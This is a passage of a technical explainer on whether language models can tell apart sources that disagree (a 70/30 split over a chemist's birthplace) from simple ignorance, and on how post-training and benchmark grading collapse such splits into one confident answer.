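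Now suppose the sources on each chemist all agree, but the model doesn't know which answer they give. It can't tell apart the chemists in a large group. For 70% of them every document names Lyon, and for the other 30% every document names Geneva. Giving Lyon a probability of 0.7 for each chemist is correct on average, although no chemist's documents are split that way. Two sources on the same chemist always agree, so knowing the first source's answer is enough to predict the second's.

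Johnson and colleagues compare this to a student who peeks at someone else's answer, which helps only a student who doesn't already know. They train the model with the ordinary cross-entropy loss to predict both answers, and it sees the first before predicting the second. Two quantities then measure how much the peek helped:

V(y) = q(y) · [q(y | y) − q(y)]

C(y) = q(y) / q(y | y)

q(y) is the model's probability for answer y, and q(y | y) is its probability for y when given y as the first answer. V estimates the average squared gap between the model's probability and the sources' true share. C equals 1 when there is no gap. The last column of the table adds a mixed case, where the sources on a person are equally likely to split 90/10 or 50/50 and the model can't distinguish the two.

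| | Sources split 70/30 | Sources unanimous, model unsure | Split is 90/10 or 50/50, model unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sources agree | 58% | 100% | 66% |
| Lyon, after a first answer of Lyon | 70% | 100% | 75.7% |
| V for Lyon | 0 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| C for Lyon | 1 | 0.70 | 0.92 |

The total uncertainty about Lyon is the same in all three columns. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026), a theoretical successor, uses a formula that divides it into two parts:

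q(1 − q) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

Here p is the share of sources naming Lyon, and the average and variance are taken over the people the model can't tell apart. The first term on the right measures disagreement among sources, and the second measures the model's ignorance. When q = 0.7, the total is 0.21. In the first column all of it is disagreement, in the second all of it is ignorance, and in the third 0.17 is disagreement and 0.04 is ignorance.

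Johnson and colleagues prove that if the model's predictions of pairs are calibrated, V is exactly the average squared gap between the model's probability and the sources' share. The chance that a gap exceeds √(V/β) is then at most β. For example, if V is 0.0005, the gap is at most 0.1 at least 95% of the time. They also prove that the average of 1 − C limits how often the model gives an answer that no source would give. This limit doesn't cover false answers that some sources give. If 30% of sources wrongly say Geneva, a model that has learned the split has a C of 1 for Geneva.

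### Images, digits and a frozen lake

Their first experiment used photographs that more than 50 people had each labelled. The task was to predict what share of people would choose each label, which the researchers could check against the real shares. The best model trained on pairs estimated that the average squared gap between its predictions and the real shares was 0.054, and the actual gap was 0.052. They also tested an ensemble of eight separately trained networks, which uses the differences between the networks' predictions as a measure of ignorance. It estimated a gap of 0.014 when the actual gap was 0.053. On a harder version with scrambled images and extra categories, the pair model estimated 0.153 (actual gap 0.150), while the ensemble still estimated 0.014 (actual gap 0.148). An ensemble is overconfident when its networks make the same mistakes, because their predictions then differ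 very little.

In the second experiment, a transformer with 19 million parameters learned to respond to requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π" with a randomly chosen true statement about the digit. Early digits appeared more often in its training data than later ones. The researchers sampled 120 statements about each of the first 3,000 digits, and the rate of false statements was usually slightly below 1 − C, as the theory predicts. Filtering answers by C let the model answer more requests with fewer errors than filtering by probability or by grouping answers with the same meaning.

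For digit 2,506, which the model had not learned, C was 0.094 for a statement spelling out "seven" and 0.53 for a statement that the digit is even, close to the 1 in 10 and 1 in 2 chances of being right by guessing. But C also exceeded 1 for some statements, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and in rare cases it was about 10,000 or more. The extreme values tended to occur when the first answer was malformed.

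The statements about π varied in wording and detail but never contradicted each other. A third experiment came closer to combining ignorance with varied behaviour. An 85-million-parameter model imitated expert routes around a frozen lake with one unsafe patch. The experts always avoided the patch, but the model could see it only half of the time. Filtering by C rejected every route across the lake when the model couldn't see the patch, and otherwise the model chose among the experts' routes as usual.

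These models are small by current standards, and no published test appears to train a large language model on paired answers about facts. One successor, *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024), extends the method from two answers per question to any number k. More answers give more information about how the true shares vary, but the data needed grows with the number of possible answers raised to the power k. With ten cities and four answers per person, there are 10,000 combinations. Methods that compare many possible settings of a model's parameters also become impractical for large language models. According to *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026), the usual information measure for epistemic uncertainty has no workable estimator for models of this size.

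### Feeding a model its own answers

Iterative prompting applies a similar idea to a finished model, without training on pairs. Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proposed it in 2024, and *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) adapts it to computer programs. The researcher asks a question, adds the model's answer to the prompt and asks again. After grouping equivalent answers, the researcher calculates the mutual information between the first answer and the second:

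I = Σ q(a, b) log₂ [q(a, b) / (q(a) q(b))]

The sum covers every pair of answers a and b. For Maubert, the result should be zero if the model has learned a 70/30 split among sources, because the second answer doesn't depend on the first. If the sources all agree but the model doesn't know their answer, the result should be 0.88 bits, the full entropy. These values assume that the model uses its earlier answer as it would use an independent source, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee.

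Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, first checked whether a transformer can learn to use an earlier answer selectively. They trained a model with about 100 million parameters on numbered questions answered 0 or 1. Some questions had a fixed answer, while others got a new random answer each time they appeared, so the training data contained a known 50/50 disagreement. In the published examples, the model gave both answers about the same probability for either kind of question when the prompt contained no earlier answer. When the prompt did contain one, the model adopted it for questions with a fixed answer, even if it was wrong, and ignored it for the others.

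The paired test predicts this behaviour. But each question began with a digit that identified its kind, so the model didn't have to remember which questions had received conflicting answers. Documents about Maubert have no such label.

The effect was weaker on ordinary text. The researchers took the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model's leading guesses for the next word, placed a copy of the prompt containing each guess before the original prompt, and measured how far the model's uncertainty fell. They used the size of the drop to predict whether a larger LLaMA model would be confident about the same word. The method ranked a random pair of cases correctly with a probability of 0.68 to 0.71, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for the smaller model's entropy alone and 0.5 for guessing. The method failed on the Pythia models, scoring 0.53 to 0.54.

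### Classifiers on hidden states

The same researchers had more success with linear probes on the small model's internal state. They used a larger model to label the training examples. If LLaMA 7B was uncertain about the next word and LLaMA 65B was almost sure of it, they treated the small model's uncertainty as epistemic. An example is the country after "Vänern is the largest lake in". If both models were uncertain, as with the many possible words after "Vänern is", they treated it as aleatoric.

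The probe scored 0.93 on words in new Wikipedia articles for which the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits, while a threshold on that entropy scored 0.54. Without further training, the probe scored 0.79 on code and 0.88 on question-and-answer forums. The test left out cases in which the large model was moderately uncertain. Accuracy fell from 85% to about 75% when the researchers included them.

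These are good results for predicting where a larger model would be confident, but the labels don't fit Maubert's case. The small model's uncertainty is labeled aleatoric both when neither model has learned her birthplace and when both have learned that the documents conflict. If the large model gives Lyon nearly all the probability, the label is epistemic even though the documents conflict. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that the large model's own ignorance makes the labels less reliable. A classifier would have to detect that ignorance to tell contested facts from obscure ones.

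### Newer models and real disagreements

Most tests of uncertainty methods use questions with a single right answer, so any spread among answers is a sign of ignorance. *MAQA*, by Yang, Yoo and Lee, introduced a set of questions with several right answers to examine what happens without this assumption. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, then created two sets of ambiguous questions with reference distributions over the answers. They report that existing uncertainty estimators did little better than chance on such questions. Contradictory sources raise the same problem, though they differ from several valid answers, because a model can spread its probability widely and still be exactly right about the distribution.

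*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu et al., 2026) tested 32 models on 1,094 real disagreements between web pages. For example, one page gives Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and another gives 27 August. The models answered without access to the pages, and an answer counted as complete only if it gave every documented version and nothing incorrect. Kimi K3, an open model from China, did best, with complete answers to 52.4% of the questions. It gave only some of the versions for 45.3% and failed on the remaining 2.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol gave complete answers to 45.0%, 14 percentage points more than with its reasoning turned off.

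A model that outputs exactly the two published dates has probably learned both, since two guesses would rarely match them. An answer with only one date is harder to interpret, because the model may have lost the other or just left it out of the answer.

Pan and colleagues also counted the documents supporting each version. When support for the less common version was one standard deviation higher, the rate of complete answers was 15.1 percentage points higher. The same increase in support for the more common version was mainly associated with fewer failures and more one-sided answers. This suggests that models retain a minority claim if it appears often enough in their training data. However, the counts came from a public collection of web pages, not the tested models' own training data. The study also did not compare document shares with probabilities or ask for paired answers.

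### Copying, similar sources and missing pairs

Models often copy an answer from the prompt regardless of what they have learned, as in Jeripity Venkata's tests with false sentences. If adding "Geneva" to a prompt raises that answer's probability from 0.3 to 0.9, iterative prompting would misclassify a model as ignorant even if it had learned the 70/30 split. A model asked for another answer may also avoid repeating itself, which could make its ignorance look like learned disagreement.

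Training on real pairs reduces this problem, since copying then lowers the loss only where sources tend to agree. For a finished model, a researcher could insert a city that no document gives, such as Turin. If Turin gains as much as Geneva, the model is probably just copying. The researcher should also vary the phrasing of the inserted answer. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) provides 19 types of expression of belief that keep the claim constant.

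A first answer can also reveal what kind of source it comes from. In the earlier example, 60 of 65 news articles and 10 of 35 reference works give Lyon. If both answers in a pair always come from the same kind of source, they agree 76% of the time instead of 58%, and a first answer of Lyon raises the probability that the second is also Lyon from 70% to 83%. V is then 0.092, so the test counts nearly half of the uncertainty as ignorance, although the model may have learned both groups' shares exactly. *Counterfactual Inference of Second Opinions* (2022) handles a similar dependence among human experts by grouping those who tend to make similar predictions. For Maubert, researchers could draw the two documents independently from the whole collection or name the type of source in the question. If the question specifies that both sources are newspapers, the first answer should no longer affect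 the second.

The lack of suitable training data is harder to overcome. Models usually train on one document at a time, and an author who writes that Maubert was born in Lyon will rarely say Geneva two paragraphs later. Ordinary training therefore teaches a model that statements within one text agree, even when separate texts don't. Ahdritz and colleagues put a marker for the start of a new document between the earlier answer and the repeated prompt. In one comparison, removing the marker lowered their method's score from 0.68 to 0.56, so the models treat a new document differently.

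Johnson and colleagues suggest collecting paired answers for fine-tuning, which requires far less data than pretraining. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* suggests getting these pairs through crowd-sourcing or distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's answers. Two samples from a larger model are independent, but they reflect that model's probabilities, which may have collapsed onto the majority answer. Developers with a searchable corpus could instead pair documents about the same fact. However, facts that appear only once could not be paired, and these are the facts a model is least likely to know.

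### No test yet on facts with a known split

No published study appears to have applied any of these methods to facts that a language model memorized from documents that disagreed in known proportions. The split was known for the photographs, but the model could see each image and didn't have to recall anything. It was also known for the numbered questions, but a label revealed it. Pham and colleagues planted contradictory biographies that would suit such a test, but used them to trace how the network arrives at each answer.

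The high scores therefore don't show that a model can distinguish a contested birthplace from a forgotten one. If a developer used such a score to decide when an assistant should say "sources disagree", the assistant could say so when it was only guessing, or treat a real dispute as a gap in its knowledge.

Training a model on invented biographies could provide the missing test. For one group of people, 70% of many documents would name one city and 30% another. For a second group, all the documents would name the same city, but there would be so few that the model gives its preferred answer a probability of only about 0.7. The groups should otherwise look alike, with no label to distinguish them. A researcher would then give the model an answer from a separate document and measure how far its probabilities moved. If they moved much more for the second group, the model would have retained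 some information about why it was uncertain. If they moved equally for both, it might have kept the probabilities without any usable record of the reason for its uncertainty.

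## How post-training turns a spread of answers into one

A base model may give Lyon a probability of 0.7 and Geneva 0.3 as Irène Maubert's birthplace, while the assistant made from it answers Lyon every time. Post-training can cause this change, and it usually has several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example answers with the same cross-entropy loss as in pretraining. In preference training, people or another model compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the preferred kind. Reinforcement learning from human feedback does this with a reward model, a separate network that predicts a score for each answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the comparisons without a separate reward model. Some developers add reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems.

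### What a reward does to a 70/30 split

Training on reward alone would push a model towards whatever scores highest, including nonsense that happens to get a good score. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for departing from the starting model, and maximize:

E[R(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

R(y) is the reward for answer y, π₀ is the starting model's distribution, π is the new one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best solution by setting the slope of this expression to zero for every answer, while keeping the total probability at 1. This gives ln π(y) = ln π₀(y) + R(y)/β + a constant, or:

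π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(R(y)/β)

With only two answers, the constant cancels. If d is Lyon's reward minus Geneva's, then:

π(Lyon) / π(Geneva) = (0.7 / 0.3) · e^(d/β)

| d/β | Lyon | Geneva |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 24.0% | 76.0% |
| 0 | 70.0% | 30.0% |
| 1 | 86.4% | 13.6% |
| 2 | 94.5% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 0.3% |

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. At a β of 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.01 would raise the probability of Lyon to 99.998%. A rater who looks Maubert up and finds one of the 70 Lyon documents could easily create a difference of that size.

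The reward can also favour the minority answer. Geneva becomes more likely than Lyon once its reward is more than 0.85β higher, so raters who check facts carefully can train a model to give a true answer that most documents contradict. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training reduces some common misconceptions.

If both cities earn the same reward, the split stays at 70/30 however weak the penalty is. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves this for any number of equally rewarded best answers. GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the reward of good answers that the starting model rarely gives, so that all good answers become equally probable. That would restore variety, but Lyon and Geneva would each get 50% instead of their shares in the documents.

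### Raters' taste for typical text

Even when two answers are equally good, raters may prefer the one that sounds more familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, tested for this in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for both correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating and calculated how probable each answer was under a base model. Raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful. The researchers describe this by adding a term to the reward:

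R(y) = R_true(y) + α ln π₀(y)

Here α measures the preference for typical text. They estimated it as 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. Substituting this reward into the earlier solution gives:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ · e^(R_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

For two equally good answers, this has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/γ, except that it changes the model's parameters. If α equals β, then γ is 2 and Lyon's probability rises from 70% to 84.5%. If α is four times β, then γ is 5 and Lyon's probability rises to 98.6%.

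We can't put the measured 0.57 directly into this formula to predict what happens to Maubert's birthplace, because Zhang and colleagues used the average log probability per token and their result depends on the scale of the ratings. They also compared whole answers, and the more typical answer in a pair may simply have had smoother wording. A rater who can't check a birthplace might likewise prefer the more familiar city, but the HelpSteer result doesn't establish that.

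The formula has the same form as the equation for comparing document shares with probabilities, but uses the base model's probability in place of the document share. Here b is γ, and a is the difference in true reward divided by β. An assistant with a high b could therefore have started from a base model that matched the documents exactly. In that case, researchers who tested only the assistant would wrongly conclude that pretraining had discarded the minority answer.

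### Models before and after post-training

GPT-4 is an early and well-known example of the change. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but that reinforcement learning made its calibration worse.

Nakkiran and colleagues later compared many more models and let them answer freely. They ran more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics, with models of 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and used the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, while many assistants were overconfident. In one series based on Mistral 7B, the base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version that also went through DPO. This fits their theory, because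 supervised fine-tuning keeps the cross-entropy loss and DPO does not. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found that DPO gave the worst calibration of the methods it compared, and improved it with further fine-tuning designed for calibration.

Some of the overconfidence may come from sources other than the reward. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports a finding that assistants are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it. Base models are not always calibrated either. When Nakkiran and colleagues had them reason step by step about mathematics, the most common answer was often right but made up too small a share of the samples. The researchers also don't expect their theory to hold for questions about popular misconceptions, where a model can be calibrated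 to its training text but not to the truth.

Variety also declines. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) measured this by asking models to pick an option at random with stated probabilities. They compared the requested and actual shares using the same distance as in the human-vote comparison, where 0 is a perfect match. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the meaning of poems varied when a model repeatedly continued the same text.

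| Stage | OLMo 2: distance from the requested shares | Tulu 3 70B: variety of poems |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 | 45.4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 | 20.8% |
| After DPO | 0.411 | 10.8% |

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks then raised OLMo 2's distance to 0.442. Jang and colleagues tested whether any additional training would raise the distance. The original Qwen2.5 base model had a distance of 0.203, and the assistant had 0.540. A Qwen2.5 model that had continued pretraining on trillions of tokens, mostly without instructions, had a distance of 0.168. When they added only a fraction of the assistant's parameter changes to the base model, larger fractions produced larger distances.

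Studies disagree about whether supervised fine-tuning reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Liu in which this stage preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After post-training, 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, got answers that all meant the same thing. These questions are more like the question of Maubert's birthplace than poems are, since web text probably contains both the misconception and its correction. But the Tulu model lost more than half its variety during supervised fine-tuning, and Jang and colleagues found a large loss in a Mistral assistant that reportedly had no reinforcement learning, so preference training is not the only cause.

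### Describing a split without reproducing it

An assistant may be able to report a distribution that its separate answers don't follow. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%. It chose A in all 200 attempts, and when they swapped the percentages, it switched to B. When they asked it to describe the distribution in one reply, it gave 70% and 30%. On some of their tasks, the leading option was more than 14 nats ahead of the next one in log probability. Recovering a 70/30 split from a gap of 14 nats would take a temperature of about 17, but the service allows at most 2.

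One exception was Llama 3.1 8B, whose distance from the 70/30 split fell from 0.15 to 0.02 after post-training. More importantly, the prompt stated the percentages, so describing them did not require any memory of training documents.

Two other experiments did rely on memory. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to estimate how Americans had answered 100 survey questions. Its direct estimates differed from the real results by an average distance of 0.22, compared with 0.46 when it answered as 100 simulated people. Zhang and colleagues asked models to name a US state. Ordinary requests mostly produced a few states, such as California and Texas. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for states with probabilities, its average probabilities were close to how often each name appears in RedPajama, an open collection of pretraining text (Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.12).

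Post-training evidently leaves some information about frequencies that doesn't appear in ordinary answers. But neither result shows that a model can report how many documents support Lyon. GPT-4o may have learned published survey results, and Claude could have based its figures partly on the states' populations. All the states were correct answers, so none of the documents had to contradict each other.

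### Why grading favours a single answer

The tests that developers use to compare models create another incentive. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks give credit only for a correct result and none for "I don't know". On those tests, guessing never scores worse than admitting uncertainty, and it scores better on average whenever the guess has some chance of being right. Developers who train models to do well on such tests may therefore teach them to guess.

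Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. Answering is then worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds t.

Suppose a test contains many questions like Maubert's, and the documents' majority answer matches the answer key 70% of the time. A model that always names the majority city would be right 70% of the time, while one that samples the two cities in proportion to their shares of the documents (70% and 30%) would be right 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

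| Penalty for an error | Always name the majority city | Sample the cities 70/30 | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 1 point (t = 0.5) | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 3 points (t = 0.75) | −0.20 | −0.68 | 0 |

(The paper gives the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.) In every row, a model that always names the majority city scores higher than one that names each city as often as the documents do. Standard grading therefore favours collapse to one answer, even when a guess is worthwhile.

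The most informative reply would be "Sources differ between Lyon and Geneva", but a strict grader who expects one city would give it no credit. If a more generous grader gave it half a point, naming Lyon would still earn more in the first row, though not in the second. Penalizing errors isn't enough to fix this, because a useful report of a dispute would still get the same score as a plain refusal. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real answers can express uncertainty in more ways than their three categories allow.

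The incentive is weaker if the grader accepts "Lyon, although some sources say Geneva", which names the expected city first. The argument is also theoretical. It concerns which answers score highest and doesn't measure how much benchmarks have changed any particular model.

### Rewarding a model for mentioning both sides

The same reward formula can make a model's answers mention disagreement. Suppose a base model outputs Lyon 69% of the time, Geneva 30% of the time, and a statement that sources differ 1% of the time. If raters give that statement a reward advantage of 5β over the other two answers, its probability rises to 60%. A developer could get this effect by telling raters to prefer balanced answers on disputed subjects. The raters wouldn't need to know how the training documents were divided, and the formula doesn't require that information.

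Measuring whether an answer reports a disagreement is easiest when the researcher supplies the sources. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, start with an answer and a set of documents. A language model divides the answer into separate claims, then labels each document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. Their first score is the fraction of claims that have documents on both sides. The second averages this ratio over all the claims:

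contradicting documents / (supporting + contradicting documents)

Lower is better for both scores. If seven supplied documents give Lyon as Maubert's birthplace and three give Geneva, the answer "Maubert was born in Lyon" scores 1 on the first measure and 0.3 on the second. An answer that some sources give Lyon and others Geneva can score 0 on both, because a document counts as support if it backs any part of the claim.

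To check the labelling, the researchers combined existing datasets into 2,293 examples of ambiguous questions, altered facts and differing opinions. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the labeller, the method was 93.5% accurate at identifying whether documents conflicted over a claim. Of 50 sampled errors, 28 came from mistakes in the datasets' own labels.

They then gave three models web pages with opposing views on 100 subjects and asked for a three-paragraph report on each. Some prompts also told the model to be cautious and acknowledge conflicts, and others gave detailed rules for doing so.

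| Fraction of claims with documents on both sides | No instruction | Brief instruction | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 |

The instructions made little difference, but the score may understate how balanced the reports were. If a report contains "A gives Lyon. B gives Geneva", the method can split this into two claims and count each as one-sided. Liu and colleagues suggest that the detailed rules may have produced more such sentences.

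Telling a model about specific conflicts helped more. On TruthfulQA, four models first answered using ten Google results. The researchers then used ConflictScore to find conflicts, showed them to the model and asked it to answer again. Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 4.1 percentage points. Among questions with detected conflicts, the second attempt corrected 37% to 74% of the wrong answers and made 1.6% to 3.9% of the right ones wrong. One model changed a correct answer about chewing gum in Singapore because several search results said that chewing it was illegal, although only importing and selling it are illegal. ConflictScore gives every document equal weight, so it doesn't identify which side is more reliable.

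All of these conflicts were in documents supplied with the prompt, so the results show how well models report a disagreement they can read, not whether they can recall one from training.

### What a stated disagreement draws on

Models can also report disputes without being given any documents, as they did in the tests on conflicting web pages and disputed inventions. A model that gives the right rival names or dates must have learned them, so a general habit of caution can't fully explain these answers.

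The model may still not have detected the disagreement by comparing documents. An encyclopaedia article might itself say that sources differ over whether Maubert was born in Lyon or Geneva. The model could repeat that sentence by recalling it, without combining the 70 documents that give one city with the 30 that give the other. Well-known disputes are probably described this way in many documents. This also makes it harder to interpret the finding that models gave more complete answers when the less common version had more support, because a better-supported version is more likely to appear in an article about the dispute.

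If post-training instead rewarded "sources differ" mainly on politics, a model might say it out of habit about a politician's undisputed birthplace but give a single city for Maubert. In current assistants, memory most likely supplies the rival answers, and post-training affects whether the model mentions them. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers improved when it reasoned first, which fits this account because the extra versions must have been available to it without any new documents.

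Researchers could test this with invented chemists and politicians. No training document would mention a disagreement. For every politician in the post-training examples, the training documents would give two conflicting cities, and the correct reply would name both. For every chemist, the documents would agree, and the correct reply would name one city. The model could learn to name both cities either when the person is a politician or when the documents conflict. Tests on new people would show which rule it had learned.

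| New person | If the model uses the stored disagreement | If it has learned a habit about politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Politician, documents agree | Names one city | Says that sources differ |
| Chemist, documents conflict | Names both cities | Names one city |

As a further check, the researchers could train a second model without some of the minority documents, as in the test proposed for reworded questions, and repeat the same post-training. They could also vary the split to find the smallest minority the assistant still reports.
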